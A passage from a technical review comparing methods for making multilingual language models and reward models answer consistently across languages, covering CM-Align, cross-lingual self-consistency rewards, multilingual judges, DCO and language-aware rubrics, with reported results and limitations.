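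An experiment with English and Swahili shows what RankC leaves out. Before training, RankC was 49.4 percent:

| Setting | RankC after training (%) | Change in English accuracy (points) | Change in Swahili accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both languages move equally | 59.2 | −4.8 | +2.3 |
| Swahili stays nearly fixed | 59.5 | −11.7 | +0.2 |
| English stays nearly fixed | 56.6 | About 0 | +4.2 |

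The setting that produced the highest agreement also did the most damage. The experiments covered facts, general knowledge, common sense and school mathematics, but not contested values. Liu and colleagues warn that enforcing consistency too strictly could erase legitimate cultural differences.

### Choosing answers that resemble the English one

*CM-Align* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses English more directly. The chatbot writes 30 answers to each prompt in every training language. The English answer that agrees best with the other English answers becomes the reference. In every other language, the answer most like the reference is labelled "chosen" and the answer least like it "rejected". The researchers then train the chatbot on these pairs with DPO.

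The measure of likeness depends on the task. For mathematics it is the final number, for programming the similarity of the code, and for general requests the similarity of numerical representations of the answers' meaning. Llama 3.2 3B improved on all three kinds of task:

| Task | Languages tested | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, accuracy | 10 | 58.8 | 65.1 |
| Programming, solved at first attempt | 7 | 29.4 | 47.4 |
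| General requests, win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7 | 33.6 | 42.8 |

The most typical English answer works better as a reference than one picked at random. In mathematics, it was right 90.8 percent of the time, compared with 81.0 percent for a randomly chosen English answer. For the remaining 9 percent or so of questions, the method trained the model to prefer the English error in the other languages.

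General requests are the most relevant to preference models, although the test did not examine values separately. For these requests, the method rewards a Hindi answer for meaning the same as the English one. If the chatbot's most typical English advice on grief was about rest and friends, a Hindi answer about religious comfort would probably become the rejected example, even though no Hindi speaker had expressed a preference.

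### Rewards for matching answers across languages

In *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026) rewarded a chatbot for giving answers that were common in a target distribution. The chatbot translated 1,000 English mathematics questions and answered each one 32 times per language. The reward for an answer was the logarithm of its share in the target distribution.

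The target can be the chatbot's answers in the same language, its English answers, or its answers in all languages combined. Suppose the right answer is 12, and the chatbot gives it 80 percent of the time in English but 30 percent in Hindi, where it otherwise answers 15. With equal numbers of answers in the two languages, the rewards in Hindi would be:

| Hindi answer | Target: Hindi | Target: English | Target: both combined |
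|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (right) | −1.20 | −0.22 | −0.60 |
| 15 (wrong) | −0.36 | −1.61 | −0.80 |

A target based on Hindi alone would reinforce the error. The other targets favour the right answer because English is more reliable on this question. If the percentages were reversed, the English target would reward the wrong answer, while the combined target would still favour the right one.

The choice of target also affected accuracy in the experiments. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 44.2 percent on a mathematics test before training, 48.8 percent after training with same-language targets, 61.0 with English and 59.6 with all languages combined. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the combined target was slightly better than English. Elhady and colleagues prefer the combined target because it doesn't assume that one language is always best, though the 7-billion-parameter model got slightly worse in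 Swahili with it.

They also measured consistency within and between languages separately, which provides the same-language baseline that many studies lack. Both rose, and consistency within a language remained higher. The tests covered only mathematics and science. The method needs final answers that are identical in every language, such as numbers, so it can't be applied directly to advice on grief. Extending it to tasks without checkable answers remains future work.

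### Judges that reconsider when languages disagree

Fu and Lu apply a similar idea to generative judges. Their judge translates an item into four languages and gives a verdict with reasons in each. The method calculates the share of language pairs with matching verdicts and stops if it exceeds 0.8. Otherwise, the judge reads all the verdicts and reasons and tries again, for up to three rounds. If one of the four verdicts differs, the share falls to 0.5, so the judge stops early only when all four match.

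Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on a test of what pronouns refer to rose from 67.0 to 72.9 percent, and its kappa rose from 0.22 to 0.39. GPT-4.1 gained 2.5 points of accuracy on questions about causes. The judge's parameters don't change, so nothing carries over from one item to the next, although Fu and Lu call it "self-evolving". They suggest using the improved verdicts as training data, which could make the gains permanent.

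When Fu and Lu allowed more than three rounds, agreement kept rising but accuracy fell. They suspect that the extra rounds suppress useful disagreement. The procedure also can't correct an error that the judge makes in every language, because the process ends once the verdicts are unanimous. The items covered causes, stories, reading, pronouns and general knowledge, and all had a known right answer, so the results don't show how the judge would handle a real difference in preferences.

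### Comparing the methods

Qi and colleagues tested INCLINE, English-led training, CALM and DCO on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. INCLINE adjusts a model's internal representations while it answers. English-led training uses translated English answers as the chosen answers in DPO. The researchers class CM-Align as English-led training but tested an older method of this kind, MAPO. CALM trains on the answer that wins a majority vote across languages.

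The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B after training on all languages together. Each cell gives the change in RankC, then the change in accuracy, in percentage points. The table omits INCLINE because it works on only two languages at a time.

| Method | Facts | General knowledge | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM | +2.3 / +2.1 | +2.4 / +1.2 | +0.6 / 0.0 |
| English-led training | +21.0 / +18.1 | +1.2 / −0.3 | −1.4 / −13.4 |
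| DCO | +15.6 / +15.0 | +8.9 / +2.5 | +10.1 / +5.2 |

DCO and CALM both raised RankC for every model on every test, but CALM never raised it by more than 2.4 points. Unreliable votes weakened CALM, since the winning answer was right only 39 to 60 percent of the time, depending on the model and test. Three of the five people who ran the comparison had also helped develop DCO, so an independent replication would be valuable.

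The gains didn't carry over well to other kinds of question. Training on facts, where the answers are names and places, hardly changed consistency on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. Training on multiple-choice questions about common sense helped more, raising RankC by 4 to 7 points with DCO. Since transfer is this limited between two kinds of factual question, we can't assume it would extend to preferences about tone or religion.

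Qi and colleagues also tested whether consistency training damages local knowledge. They used questions whose right answers differ between English and another language, such as when people usually shower. After DCO training on facts, Qwen2.5's accuracy on these questions rose by 0.5 points in Chinese and 1.7 in Persian. This is mildly reassuring, but the Persian set had only 60 questions, so the gain there was one more correct answer. The model had also scored only 16 percent in Persian before the training, so it had little local knowledge to lose.

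In a test of open-ended questions about everyday life, most changes in accuracy were small. The largest drop was 4.3 points, for Gemma 3 in languages other than English. These questions are more closely related to values than anything else in the comparison, but they are about what people in a place usually do, not which of two answers they would prefer.

### Perfect agreement by copying English

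The simplest way to make a chatbot fully consistent is to have it answer every question in English and translate the answer. Suppose it answers 80 of 100 factual questions correctly in English and 60 in Hindi, and five of those 60 are questions it gets wrong in English. With translated answers, the two languages agree on every question and Hindi accuracy rises to 80 percent. But the chatbot now repeats its 20 English errors in Hindi, including on the five questions it used to get right in Hindi.

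Copying English answers into Hindi may still be worthwhile for facts. On local matters where the right answers differ, though, a copied answer that is right for English speakers is wrong for Hindi speakers. On contested preferences, copying gives Hindi speakers whatever the English training rewarded.

INCLINE produced even less meaningful agreement. After Qi and colleagues fitted it to factual questions and tested it on general knowledge, Aya's RankC rose by 26.5 points, but its accuracy fell by 27.2 points, to about the 25 percent expected from guessing. The model had begun to choose nearly the same option letters regardless of the question.

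DCO, CM-Align and the rewards for matching answers all train chatbots, not reward models. A developer could adapt the idea to a classifier by adding a penalty to its training:

penalty = [(score of A − score of B in English) − (score of A − score of B in Hindi)]²

This penalty pushes the model to prefer the same answer by the same margin in both languages, but it doesn't constrain the offset between the two languages' scores, so anchor pairs would have to set that. The developer should apply the penalty only to facts and firm limits, and even there should check accuracy as well as agreement, because the penalty is zero for a model that is wrong by the same margin in both languages.

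### Rubrics with shared principles and local forms

A rubric is a list of written criteria that can treat different behaviours differently within one score. The reward is usually a weighted sum of how well an answer meets each criterion. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* proposes language-aware rubrics, in which broad principles stay the same while the detailed criteria depend on the language, the dialect, the relationship between the speakers and the social setting.

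For a message to an elderly uncle, the rubric might give 60 percent of the weight to accuracy and 40 percent to respect. The criterion for respect could require the formal word for "you" in Hindi and a polite explanation in English, which has only one word for "you". A Hindi message that uses the intimate "you" might score 1 for accuracy and 0.2 for respect, which gives 0.68 overall. A reward model trained in English may never have learned to lower the score for the wrong "you".

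Written criteria also let people see and dispute what a developer rewards. If Hindi speakers think the rule about "you" is too strict for a close family, they can object to it, whereas they could hardly find such a rule among a classifier's parameters. But the survey also warns that rubrics can make cultural or political bias look like an objective standard. It recommends involving the people affected in writing and revising the criteria.

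Language-aware rubrics are still a proposal, and the survey's main text reports no test of them. The closest evidence comes from the judges that wrote culture-specific criteria before choosing an answer, but only about three points of their improvement seemed to come from the method itself. A direct test would compare one translated rubric with a language-aware version on answers that local judges had already ranked. It would also check that the same judge applies both versions equally well in each language, because a judge that reads Hindi poorly would gain little from even a carefully written Hindi criterion.
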